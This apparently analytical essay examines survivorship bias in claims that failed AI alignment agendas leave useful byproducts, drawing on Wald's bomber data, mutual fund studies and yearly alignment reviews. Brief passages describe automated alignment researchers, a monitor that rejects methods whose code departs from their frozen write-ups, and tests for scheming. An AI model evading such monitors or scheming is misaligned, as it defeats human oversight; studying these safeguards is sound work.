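# Survivorship bias in stories of failed alignment agendas that paid off through byproducts

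## The byproduct story and why it may mislead

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their builders and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than those people. The field has no settled method, so researchers divide their effort among agendas. An agenda is a line of research that one or more people pursue over several papers or projects, with a stated route to making AI safe.

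In 2023 Gavin and collaborators posted an index of active alignment agendas on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most entries have a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which explains how the research should lead to safer AI. In ambitious mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers would recover the algorithms a neural network has learned, use them to work out whether the model will do something bad, and delete or edit it if so. The compilers guessed that about 80 people worked on this full time. Another entry, an interpretability project on one of Google's training methods, had one researcher and $86,000.

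A faded agenda is one whose original route to safety nobody still pursues, as far as anyone knows. Its researchers may have changed their minds, run out of money or found something they liked better, and their organisation may be doing well. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, for example, has several live entries in the 2023 index, whose compilers also mention its "defunct" work on fine-tuning models to be harmless. Turnover seems high. Gavin wrote that in the five years since entering the field "the live agendas have changed completely". That is one participant's impression, not a count, but even if it is only half right, many agendas have faded.

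### What people say about failed agendas

In the usual byproduct story, an agenda fails but leaves something useful behind. A byproduct is a tool, method, result or dataset that came out of the agenda, was not its goal, and has users outside it.

Few people state the byproduct story as a general claim about alignment research. It tends to come up in passing, when someone is weighing the record of an organisation or a research style. One participant in an online discussion told most of this story about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that, by the participant's estimate, accounted for about half of all thinking about alignment until 2018. The participant said that MIRI's work on decision theory, logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved) and similar topics turned out not to matter much for training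 large neural networks, but was probably good for the field anyway and might still provide useful tools. The example is incomplete because a tool that might turn out useful is not yet a byproduct, since it may have no outside users.

A researcher who studies the history of the field tells a looser version of the byproduct story. The researcher admitted to being suspicious of people who claim to have found a path to alignment, but excited by some of their "productive mistakes". In this version, the byproduct can be an insight, or an assumption that the failure exposed.

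BorisTheBrave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, gives a small-scale example of the byproduct story from one person's sabbatical. Some of the projects produced useful output. Others failed fast, and BorisTheBrave wrote up those that "still have something to say", even where the results were mostly negative. This selection sensibly spares readers' time, but anyone who judged failed projects by the write-up would miss the failures it left out.

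The story appeals to people whose plans have not worked. According to *What just happened?*, an essay about motivated reasoning in AI safety, it is easy to rationalise why a line of research has an impact, since the future could go many ways and the past could have gone many ways without the research. Someone looking back on a failed agenda can usually name something it led to, but nobody can rerun history without the agenda. A convenient claim can still be true, and MIRI's logical inductors exist regardless of why people mention them.

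People who conclude that failed alignment agendas usually leave something useful behind are generalizing from the agendas they remember. If they remember an agenda partly because of its byproduct, they are exposed to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that stayed visible.

### Bombers and mutual funds

The best-known illustration of survivorship bias is a story from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military wanted to armour its bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told the officers to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman found in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that much of this is reconstruction. Wald's memoranda for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University contain no advice about armour. Casselman softened his verdict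 in a postscript, because W. Allen Wallis, Wald's colleague there, had recalled in 1980 that the military did lean towards protecting the most-hit parts. The memoranda only just survived. Wallis came across them in a box of old papers when he moved house, and the analyst who sorted the box kept only Wald's items.

The calculation in them is worth following. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint, takes a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Nobody can inspect the other 41. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought them all down and that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. He then counts hits as if the guns had fired dummy bullets, so that no plane drops out early. On that footing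 the 68 planes are a fraction *q* of all those with one hit, the 29 are a fraction *q*² of those with two, and so on. Since 160 planes took at least one hit,

68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160,

and *q* comes out at about 0.85.

Wald can now estimate how vulnerable each part is. The engines make up 27% of the plane's area but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits. If bullets land in proportion to area, some planes hit in the engines did not return. To get the chance of surviving a hit on a given part, Wald multiplies the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by that part's share of observed hits and divides by its share of the area. A plane has a 61% chance of surviving one hit to the engines and a 95% chance of surviving one to the fuselage.

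All of this depends on knowing where bullets land, and Wald showed that this cannot be determined from the returning planes alone. If every hit on the survivors is in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or a hit there may always be fatal. The survivors would look the same either way. Wald needed facts from outside the sample, including the number of planes that set out and the spread of hits. An analyst could take the spread from the known dispersion of the guns or find it by test firing.

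Economists have measured the same bias in mutual funds. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into others, and many databases then drop them, so the average of the surviving funds overstates the industry's performance. To avoid this, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors had earned.

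People usually cite the result as a bias of about 0.9 percentage points a year. That matches Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), who restate their earlier estimate as 90.6 basis points (0.906 percentage points) in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*. But they also give a range of 0.4 to 1 point, depending on the length of the period. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart (1997) gives a wider range for the 1996 estimates, from zero to two points, depending on how one measures performance.

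After an adjustment for risk, the larger funds that survived lagged their benchmark by 0.13% a year, and those that vanished lagged it by 2.88%. Elton and colleagues applied these averages to all 342 common-stock funds from 1976, of which 125 had merged or closed by the end of 1993. They got an overall lag of 1.13% a year, compared with the 0.13% an analyst would have reported from the survivors' records alone.

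The bias can also make a minority look like a majority. *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*, a press article, reports that 60% of actively managed large-company funds beat the S&P 500 over five years. Once analysts included the merged and liquidated funds, the share fell below half.

Survivorship bias grows with the length of the record. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, a later paper by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues with the same title as Carhart's draft, studied 2,071 funds, of which 725 had disappeared by the end of 1995. The bias was 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and about one point in samples longer than fifteen years. The paper attributes this growth to funds typically disappearing after several poor years rather than one. The bias does not always make results look better, since looking only at survivors in the same data weakened the evidence that good funds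 stay good. There is therefore no standard discount to apply to a success story, because the bias depends on what removed the missing cases.

### A hundred faded agendas

Suppose 100 alignment agendas have faded and 10 of them left a tool as a byproduct. People remember 9 of those 10, because the tool keeps the agenda's name in circulation, but only 9 of the other 90.

| | Left a byproduct | Left none | Share with a byproduct |
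|---|---|---|---|
| All faded agendas | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Agendas people remember | 9 | 9 | 50% |

In the example, anyone who relies on memory or asks colleagues will conclude that half of all failed agendas leave something useful, when the true rate is one in ten. They get the rate wrong even though nobody has lied or misjudged any individual case.

Forgetting alone does not distort the rate. If people remembered half of each group, they would recall 5 agendas with a byproduct and 45 without, and the rate would still be 10%. The distortion comes entirely from the difference between the two recall rates, so a later correction requires an estimate of that difference.

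A different field might have only 20 faded agendas, 10 of which left a byproduct. If people remember 90% of those that left a byproduct and 90% of those that didn't, they again recall 9 of each, but this time the 50% is correct. Someone who knows only the 18 remembered agendas cannot tell which field they are in. Wald had the same difficulty with the two areas of the plane.

The alignment field's memory of what it has tried may be lopsided, with some failures missing. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of what people had abandoned and why, or of which agendas had merely changed their names. The forum post *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* observes that MIRI is so secretive that, for some research areas, nobody outside really knows what it tried and what failed, so outsiders can't count those failures.

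But some agendas are famous because they failed. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people took it as a sign that all similar approaches were doomed, and people may remember a failure that large better than a modest tool. Alignment researchers also write a lot in public, so there is often a post about even an abandoned project. On balance, people probably remember agendas with byproducts better, since those who use a tool have a recurring reason to mention where it came from. However, the nine-to-one ratio in the example is made up, and the real one could be much closer to even.

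### Two questions that sound alike

The byproduct story runs two questions together. How many famous tools came from faded agendas? And how many faded agendas left a tool?

Suppose 10 of the field's 20 well-known tools came out of faded agendas, one from each. That sounds like good news for failed research, but the share of faded agendas that left a tool depends on how many there were in total. If there were 12, the share is 83%. With 100 it is 10%, and with 400 it is 2.5%. Studying the 20 tools more closely will not narrow this range, because they are the same in every case.

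Only the second question is about the base rate, which is the share of all faded agendas, remembered or not, that left a useful byproduct. Anyone deciding whether to start or fund a risky agenda needs that figure, because nobody knows at the outset which group the agenda will end up in.

People usually argue about byproducts by starting from a known success and tracing it back to the agenda it came from. This method can settle whether an agenda deserves the credit people give it, which is disputed for the famous alignment cases. However many cases accumulate, though, it cannot show how often agendas produce byproducts, because it only finds agendas that produced one.

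In a forward count, the researcher first fixes a list of agendas, the sampling frame, and only then finds out what became of each. The 1976 fund study is a good model because its frame was a published directory of the funds then in business, and the directory's publisher could not have known which funds would fail.

A complete list can still produce survivorship bias if some outcomes are missing. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) sells a fund database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title, and it does include defunct funds. But when Elton and colleagues checked the 154 small common-stock funds from 1976, they found that 51 had no monthly returns, and 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. Leaving such funds out raised average performance by about 0.36 points a year, roughly 40% of the original survivorship bias. A count of alignment agendas could have the same problem if it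 lists every agenda but lacks outcomes mostly for those that went quiet. Whoever does the count has to record those outcomes as unknown, because dropping the agendas would reintroduce the bias.

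## Deciding what counts as an agenda, a failure and a byproduct

Counting faded agendas requires deciding what qualifies as one. This is hard because alignment research doesn't divide neatly into separate agendas, and few agendas end with an announcement. The rules below were written for the counts in later sections and don't come from an existing study. Each test for a byproduct has a strict and a lenient version, because both are defensible and the choice between them changes the results a lot.

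### Agendas, teams, grants and papers

A new edition of the 2023 index has followed each year. *Methodology*, the notes on the 2025 edition, describes an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations in a messy many-to-many relation". Several organisations can work on one agenda, and one paper can belong to several agendas. The work in an agenda may share a method, an aim, or just a circle of collaborators. The compilers split and merged agendas as they worked, and they expect to adapt the scheme again in later years.

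Counting papers instead of agendas changes the byproduct rate. If an agenda produced 20 papers and outsiders still use a tool from one of them, the rate is 100% by agenda and 5% by paper. Papers are easier to count, since each has a title, a date and authors, but a paper has no route to safety that anyone could give up.

Counting by grant would suit a funder who wants to know what the money bought, but the same funding can support more than one agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists about $2.6 million from seven funders for interpretability work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory. It also lists a separate agenda, on detecting abnormal behaviour in models, that used an unknown fraction of the same sum. A count by grant would also miss the agendas that large AI companies pay for themselves, and one group in the review made up of three volunteers.

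Teams are useful to count because people notice when they close, but some teams never had an agenda. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other jobs. It had set up the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Promoting a mission is not a line of research with a route to safety, so the closure counts as a failed team but not as a faded agenda.

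The agenda is still the right unit, since the byproduct story is about agendas, but it needs two rules. One is to exclude work without a stated route to safety, such as "iterative alignment", the compilers' term for the everyday work of adjusting models until they behave better. They estimated in 2024 that more than 1,000 people did this work, and labelled it a "non-agenda". It has no leader who could abandon it. The drawback is that the rule also excludes exploratory work that never had a manifesto, some of which probably failed without anyone noticing.

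The other rule is not to split or merge entries after the count begins, because anyone who does so will already know which parts did well.

### How agendas end

The simplest ending is abandonment, when the researchers stop working on an agenda and nobody else takes it up. An agenda can be abandoned even if its researchers stay in the field. The 2024 compilers put MIRI's agent foundations work (mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason) in a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, and added that some of the people still worked on alignment elsewhere.

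An agenda can also seem to have ended when only its name has changed, so a renamed agenda is counted once and not treated as faded. Alex Altair, who had an entry in the 2024 review under his own name, commented that he now called the work Dovetail research but hadn't yet said so publicly. Without that comment, the old entry might have been recorded as an abandoned agenda and Dovetail as a new one.

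Dormant agendas are harder to classify. The compilers separate agendas with no public output that year from those they know to be inactive. In 2024 the first group included Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", supervising a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. When an agenda has no public output, its researchers may have quit, be working on something they can't publish, or have a paper running late. The rule here is to code such an agenda as unknown for two years, then as faded if a search finds nobody working on it. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but without some limit these agendas would stay unknown indefinitely, and they are probably the ones least likely to have left any byproducts.

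Some dormant agendas become active again. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes new papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on monitoring models' written reasoning. If those papers follow the same route as the Anthropic work, an agenda that looked dormant in 2024 was active a year later at other companies. A revived agenda no longer counts as faded, so every count of faded agendas needs a date.

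People can reuse a technique without reviving the agenda it came from. The 2024 compilers wondered whether OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was "the revenge of factored cognition". Factored cognition is an older alignment idea in which people or machines break a hard question into small ones. If o1's builders used this idea to make a more capable product, they did not revive it as a route to safety. Their use of it may count as a byproduct of the agenda, but only if they got the idea from the agenda.

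Absorption into other work is the hardest ending to code, because a coder could use the same fact to remove a case or to add a success. In recursive reward modelling, for example, AI assistants help people to judge work that they couldn't assess alone. The 2024 compilers reported that this agenda was "supposedly not dead" but one of the tools OpenAI would build. The rule is to look at what the new work is for. The agenda has not faded, and drops out of the count, if the larger project has the same route to safety. If the project has only borrowed the technique for a different route, the agenda has faded and may have left a byproduct.

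### The dispute over Superalignment

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team tests most of these rules. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced the team, which would work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years.

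The team lasted less than a year. By May 2024 both leaders had left, and OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

The 2024 review put only "the name" of the Superalignment team in its graveyard. A reader asked in the comments whether the team had gone too. One of the review's contributors replied that the people continuing the agenda partly overlapped with the old team. The reader answered that, according to press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and that no new work towards an automated alignment researcher seemed to be coming from the company. The contributor thought OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing the agenda to some extent, but said the main point was that it was alive in other parts of the field, and the reader agreed.

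Much of the disagreement therefore arose because one person was talking about a team and the other about an agenda. They did not settle whether the agenda had survived at OpenAI, and later evidence suggests that it mostly hadn't. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment there and no public alignment agenda. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, describes that team's work as training models to understand what users ask for, act on it within safety limits and report honestly on their own limitations. This is alignment research, but it seems to be a different approach.

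OpenAI still wants to automate research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher. Such a system might work on alignment, but the 2023 Superalignment plan depended on automated researchers doing that work. Under the rule for absorbed work, the newer project continues Superalignment only if the researcher's purpose is to align later systems.

The agenda's survival is much clearer at Anthropic. Leike moved there the month he left OpenAI, "to continue the superalignment mission", as he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). In *Alignment is not solved* he sets out much the same plan as before, which is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, and then let it work out how to align superintelligence. He thinks the automated alignment researcher is now "in sight".

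People at Anthropic have also begun testing pieces of it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then reached 0.97 in five more days, although their best method made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on a production model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix, and cited Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement for the idea of automating alignment research. Fortune (2024) reported that Kirchner was among the researchers who had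 left OpenAI.

By the definition of a faded agenda, then, this agenda has not faded, although the team no longer exists. Someone counting teams would have recorded a failure in May 2024 and might later have recorded the Anthropic work as its byproduct, when that work continues the same agenda at a different organization.

If Superalignment had faded, its reported lack of computing power would complicate how to code it. About half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the 20% of computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The failure of an agenda that nobody properly tried is poor evidence about whether the idea was any good. Such an agenda should still be counted, since losing support is an ordinary risk of starting one, but the coder should record the reason.

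### Four tests for a byproduct

An item has to pass all four tests below to count. The first three come from the definition of a byproduct. The fourth, continued use, excludes tools that everyone dropped along with the agenda, because the agenda didn't leave them behind.

| Test | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Not the goal | It was not the agenda's final goal | It was neither the final goal nor a step in the published plan |
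| Descent | Its makers worked on the agenda or credit it as a source | People made the first version as part of their work on the agenda |
| Outside use | One group at another organisation has used it, even if former members of the agenda are in the group | At least two groups with no former members have used it |
| Continued use | Outsiders used it at some point after the agenda faded | Outsiders used it more than two years after the agenda faded |

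Both versions of continued use require someone to have run the tool, applied the method or built on the result. A citation doesn't count. Descent is a weaker condition than credit, since logical inductors descend from MIRI's agenda even if somebody else would have found them a year later. A coder can check descent from the papers alone. No agenda that faded last year can pass the strict version of continued use yet, so those cases are unknown until the two years are up.

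Intended intermediate steps are the hardest results to classify. The Superalignment plan was to find a way of training models on tasks that people can't evaluate, check the resulting model, and then test the procedure by deliberately training some models to misbehave. The team's first paper, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) covered, addressed the supervision problem and introduced the weak-teacher set-up, known as weak-to-strong generalization, that Anthropic used in 2026.

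If the agenda had faded two or three years ago, weak-to-strong generalization would pass the descent test, since it came from the team. It would probably also pass the strict test of outside use, because Arb Research lists two 2025 papers on it by groups with no apparent link to the OpenAI team. But it was part of the plan, so whether Superalignment had left a byproduct would depend entirely on whether a planned step can count as one.

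There is a good argument for counting a completed planned step as a byproduct. A funder wants to know what will be left if the final goal turns out to be unreachable, and a method that works is worth having whether or not somebody planned it. The argument against is that almost any competent agenda completes a few planned steps. If those count, saying that failed agendas leave byproducts is close to saying that research produces results, and people usually mean something more surprising.

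The strict version is also flawed, because its results depend on how much the founders wrote down. The 2023 announcement mentions oversight, generalization, robustness, interpretability and adversarial testing, and says the team would probably take up entirely new areas, so almost nothing the team made could count as a byproduct. A team with a one-line plan could do the same work and have a long list of byproducts. The coder should therefore mark planned steps separately, so that readers can include or exclude them.

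### Twelve invented agendas

The 12 agendas below are made up. All of them faded more than two years ago, and each row gives its agenda's strongest candidate for a byproduct. "Strict" means the candidate passes both versions of a test, and "lenient" means it passes only the lenient one.

| Agenda | Candidate | Not the goal | Descent | Outside use | Continued use | Counts under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
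| A | Software library | strict | strict | strict | strict | both |
| B | Benchmark | strict | strict | strict | strict | both |
| C | Training method named in the plan | lenient | strict | strict | strict | lenient only |
| D | Metric named in the plan, with one outside group using it | lenient | strict | lenient | strict | lenient only |
| E | Theorem that one outside group uses | strict | strict | lenient | strict | lenient only |
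| F | Tool that only former members use, at a new company | strict | strict | lenient | strict | lenient only |
| G | Later method whose makers credit the agenda | strict | lenient | strict | strict | lenient only |
| H | Dataset that outsiders dropped a year after the agenda faded | strict | strict | strict | lenient | lenient only |
| I | Simulator that outsiders dropped before the agenda faded | strict | strict | strict | fails | neither |
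| J | Library with no outside users | strict | strict | fails | fails | neither |
| K | No candidate | – | – | – | – | neither |
| L | No candidate | – | – | – | – | neither |

Under the strict rules, 2 of the 12 agendas (17%) left a byproduct, compared with 8 (67%) under the lenient rules. Both counts use the same agendas and the same undisputed facts. Agendas I to L are coded "nothing found" under both sets of rules, which means that a stated search turned up no byproduct, though one may exist.

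No single test accounts for the gap. If a coder starts from the strict rules and relaxes only the test of outside use, E and F qualify and the rate rises to 33%. Relaxing any one of the other tests adds one agenda and raises the rate to 25%. D qualifies only if the coder relaxes two tests together, so relaxing two tests can raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The rate also depends on the rules for what counts as one agenda and when an agenda has ended. If C and D turn out to have continued elsewhere under new names, they leave the count, and the strict rate becomes 2 in 10 and the lenient rate 6 in 10. If A and B had instead been listed as one agenda, the strict rate would fall to 1 in 11, or 9%, while the lenient rate would hardly change. Two people who report 9% and 67% for the same field may therefore agree about what happened in it and differ only in how they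 count.

### Why the rules have to come first

Four tests with two versions each give 16 possible sets of rules. Applied to the 12 invented agendas, these sets produce every total from 2 to 8. A coder who sees the cases before choosing the rules can therefore get any total in that range without miscoding a case.

A coder can bias the results without being dishonest. Suppose the only users of agenda F's tool are former members who now work at another company. A coder who admires F will point out that people at another company are outsiders in any normal sense of the word. A sceptic will reply that they just took their tool with them when they changed jobs. Both have a point, but anyone who settles the rule while considering F is really deciding whether they want F to count. They may do the same with G and H, and lean the same way each time.

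Chen and colleagues guard against a similar problem. Each automated researcher must write up its proposed method before training begins. The system freezes the write-up before any results are in and later posts it beside the score, so nobody can adjust the reasoning to fit the results. A separate monitor compares the write-up with the code and rejects the method if they differ materially. The equivalent for a count of agendas is to publish a dated list and rules before searching for byproducts, and to have a second person check how each agenda was coded against the rules.

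The precaution works less well here. The automated researchers had not seen their scores, but anyone who knows enough about alignment to write these rules has already heard of the famous cases, such as training models on human feedback. Reporting both versions limits the resulting bias, because a coder who wants a high rate must also report the low one.

Some cases won't fit any rule. The coder can then amend a rule, apply the new version to every agenda already coded, and report the rate before and after the change.

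## Building a list that includes the forgotten agendas

A forward count needs a list made before the outcomes were known. A list of faded agendas written from memory in 2026 would contain the bias the count is meant to measure. Someone listing the active agendas in 2023 was much less exposed to that bias, because most of the byproducts that would later cause people to remember an agenda did not exist yet.

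An old list of the agendas active on a given day contains too many long-lived ones, an effect statisticians call length-biased sampling. If ten agendas start every year and last one year, and another ten start every year and last five, then about 10 short ones and 50 long ones are running on any day. The long ones make up 83% of the list but only half of all agendas. If 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones leave a byproduct, the true rate is 20%, but the rate on the list is 27%. These numbers are invented, but such lists probably do overstate the rate, since an agenda that runs longer has more time to produce something.

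A single list overrepresents long-lived agendas, but a series of yearly lists mostly corrects this. If the coder counts each agenda once, in the first list that includes it, short-lived and long-lived agendas appear in about the right proportions. An agenda that lasts only a few months can still start and end between two lists and be missed.

The coder also has to save a dated copy, because online lists change. Arb Research has considered updating its review in real time instead of once a year. That would be more useful to most readers, but faded agendas would drop out of the review unless somebody kept the old versions, just as closed funds dropped out of the fund databases. A reader of the 2024 edition suggested a public repository, which would avoid this by recording every change.

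### How three yearly reviews chose their entries

The 2023 index and its two successors are the closest thing the field has to such a series. In 2023, Gavin included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He left out governance and secret work, and did not look for academics who don't describe their work as alignment.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the 2023 list and moved agendas with no public output in 2024 to a separate section. Its compilers then searched preprints and conference papers for new agendas. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They included whatever seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes", and spent about an hour on each entry.

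The 2025 search was much more systematic. Arb Research collected all the year's preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. This and other searches produced more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted them, but it systematically left things out, so the team went through the links again by hand. They grouped the results into about 70 agendas and spent around two hours on each.

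The reviews grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research explains that "we looked harder and the field has grown", and looking harder seems to have mattered much more. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would turn 200 links into 288 after two years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which is growth of about 26% a year and would give 318 links. Unless each researcher also began to publish far more, most of the remaining increase came from better searching. On these figures, a search as thorough as the one in 2025 would have found at least 500 links in 2023, so the index had less than half of them.

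The number of links is a poor guide to the number of agendas, so the 2023 index did not necessarily miss half of them. Many of the extra links are probably further papers from agendas that the compilers already knew. In the 2025 review, the entry on deliberately provoking models to misbehave has 57 outputs, while the entry on tiling agents (AI systems that can modify themselves and keep their goals) has four. Some links are also duplicates. For example, one research note on tests for scheming appears twice in the same entry.

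All three reviews rely on public information, mostly papers and blog posts. Arb Research did not search private documents or chat servers. The compilers tried to include early-stage or hard-to-explain work, but say that "in general we fail" and that they mostly captured problems someone could already write a paper about. They also warn that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about relevance.

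The agendas missing from the list probably make the rate of byproducts look too high. Outsiders can pick up a tool far more easily from public papers than from a few private documents, so the missing agendas likely left fewer byproducts. Companies may be an exception, because a method from a secret project could spread through a company's products and then to other companies without anyone outside knowing where it started.

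### What is in the graveyards

The graveyards at the end of the 2024 and 2025 reviews, and the lists beside them of agendas without public output, are useful as evidence about what happened to agendas on an earlier list. They can't serve as the sampling frame themselves, because the compilers wrote them after the agendas had ended.

Besides MIRI's agent foundations work and the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, the graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes the following:

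- FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed that year
- the Cambridge branch of a university laboratory led by David Krueger
- the Alignment of Complex Systems Group's research on how language models interact with each other
- "old-school OpenAI", with the company's AGI Readiness team and the names of more than a dozen people

In 2025 Arb Research classed half of FAIR, Meta's long-running AI research laboratory, and the "science of evals" (research on how to test models properly) as defunct. A note beside the second mentions a possible exception. The agendas without public output that year included one at the company Conjecture and two at the small organisations Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, but the compilers believed all three were active in other ways.

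Few of these can be counted as agendas. The research on interacting language models fits well, since it had its own entry and theory of change in 2023. FHI was an institute whose closure might have ended several agendas, or none if the researchers continued their work elsewhere. The list of names under "old-school OpenAI" mostly records who had left. A coder would have to work out what each person had been working on and whether anyone was still working on it.

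The lists are short, but a total taken from a single copy may be wrong, because many entries were hyperlinks and some stored copies of the reviews have lost them. One copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is missing the name of MIRI's agent foundations work from the graveyard but still has the remark that some of its people continue elsewhere. A stored copy of *Methodology* has the headings for both 2025 lists with nothing under them, so anyone relying on it would conclude that no agenda had ended.

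Even allowing for lost links, the graveyards probably omit many dead agendas. If the live agendas did change completely in five years, as Gavin thought, an average of a fifth of them disappeared each year. At that rate, a list of 70 would lose 14 a year, and far fewer names than that remain in the 2025 graveyard.

One reason may be the reviews' purpose. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), the appeal that raised money for the second edition, promised to cover "progress, shutdowns, trends", but it also gave the project's original goal of helping new researchers find their way around the field and showing funders what already had money. Both groups mainly need to know who is active, so it makes sense for the compilers to spend two hours on an agenda someone could join and give a single line to one that has ended.

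### How a live agenda can vanish

An agenda that is missing from the latest edition may still be active. The 2023 index had an entry for Steve Byrnes's "social-instinct AGI", a project to understand the brain circuits behind human social instincts and perhaps build something similar into AI. The 2024 review left it out when first published. Byrnes pointed this out in the comments and said he had just posted an update on his research, and the compilers put the entry back.

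Corrections like this one are also biased towards survivors. Byrnes was still working on the agenda and had a reason to check the review. People who gave up their agenda two years ago are much less likely to notice that it is missing from the review or ask for it to be moved to the graveyard. The edited review therefore recovers live agendas better than dead ones, which skews this count even though it is fine for most readers.

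Agendas can also disappear when the compilers reorganise the list. In 2025 Arb Research replaced the top-level division between controlling and understanding models with one between "black-box" methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look inside it. It also defined agendas less by the charisma of their leaders and more by the type of solution. The 2024 list had an entry called "ARC Theory: Formalizing heuristic arguments", after the Alignment Research Center. That title is gone in 2025, but an entry called "Heuristic explanations" has five of the same people and much the same aim. Software that compared only titles would count this as one agenda ending and another starting.

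Matching entries by name could also make a dead agenda look revived. The compilers put MIRI's agent foundations work in the graveyard in 2024, and an active entry called "Agent foundations" appears in 2025. Five of the eight people named in the new entry were in the 2024 entry for Dovetail research, Alex Altair's project. The new heading is a broader category that absorbed Dovetail, and the shared name doesn't show that MIRI's agenda had restarted. To settle such cases, a coder has to compare the people, the papers and the stated route to safety.

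Even the papers listed in an entry need checking. A reader who appeared to work at AE Studio, a consultancy that funds its own alignment research, reported errors in the firm's 2025 entry. Three links led to real work but were listed under invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, and the web address given for it looked like a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the titles and did not know how many other entries were affected. The compilers say they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

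One faulty entry in about 70 is weak evidence about the error rate, but this kind of error would be damaging here. A coder who searched for users of a paper under an invented title would find none, and might code the agenda "nothing found" when its real paper had plenty of users. If the agenda has faded, there may be no author around to report the mistake. Coders can avoid it by opening every link and searching under the title on the work itself.

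### Other places to look

The 2023 index can't include agendas that had faded by then, so a coder also needs older lists. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed each year's alignment research from 2016 to 2021 and compared organisations as places to donate. These reviews go back furthest, and Larks wrote them before most of today's famous tools became well known. They mainly cover organisations and individual papers, though, so the coder has to work out which papers formed an agenda. They are probably weakest on people who worked alone and published little.

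Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 overview fills the gap between Larks's last review and the 2023 index. It explains what each group in technical alignment was trying to do and why, which makes it easier to identify each group's stated route to safety. But it covers only groups active that year and depends heavily on whom Larsen and Lifland knew about.

Grant databases are the best place to look for failures that left no trace elsewhere. A funder normally approves a grant before the work is finished, so the record exists even if the researchers never publish anything. But these databases miss unfunded work and work that companies paid for. The 2024 compilers could not name a funder for one agenda, on formalising the boundary between an agent and its environment, which they estimated took up half of one person's time. A grant description may also be only a sentence long, with no theory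 of change, and the 2025 review no longer collects funding figures that could help match grants to agendas.

Two narrower lists have instructive gaps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classifies the safety papers of leading AI companies, so it leaves out nonprofits, universities and independent researchers. Its first version also missed some relevant papers because of errors in the code. The researchers corrected it, described the errors and kept the original available. Anyone compiling a list to count from should do the same. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* starts from a spreadsheet of known organisations. When a reader named some that were missing, the author replied that they had never come up in the search.

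The 2023 index is still the best choice for a first forward count. It includes one-person projects, it usually gives a theory of change, and its agendas have had three years to produce outcomes. The older lists and the grant records can then supply agendas it missed.

### Estimating how many agendas are on no list

Merging these lists would still leave some agendas out. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many, using the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

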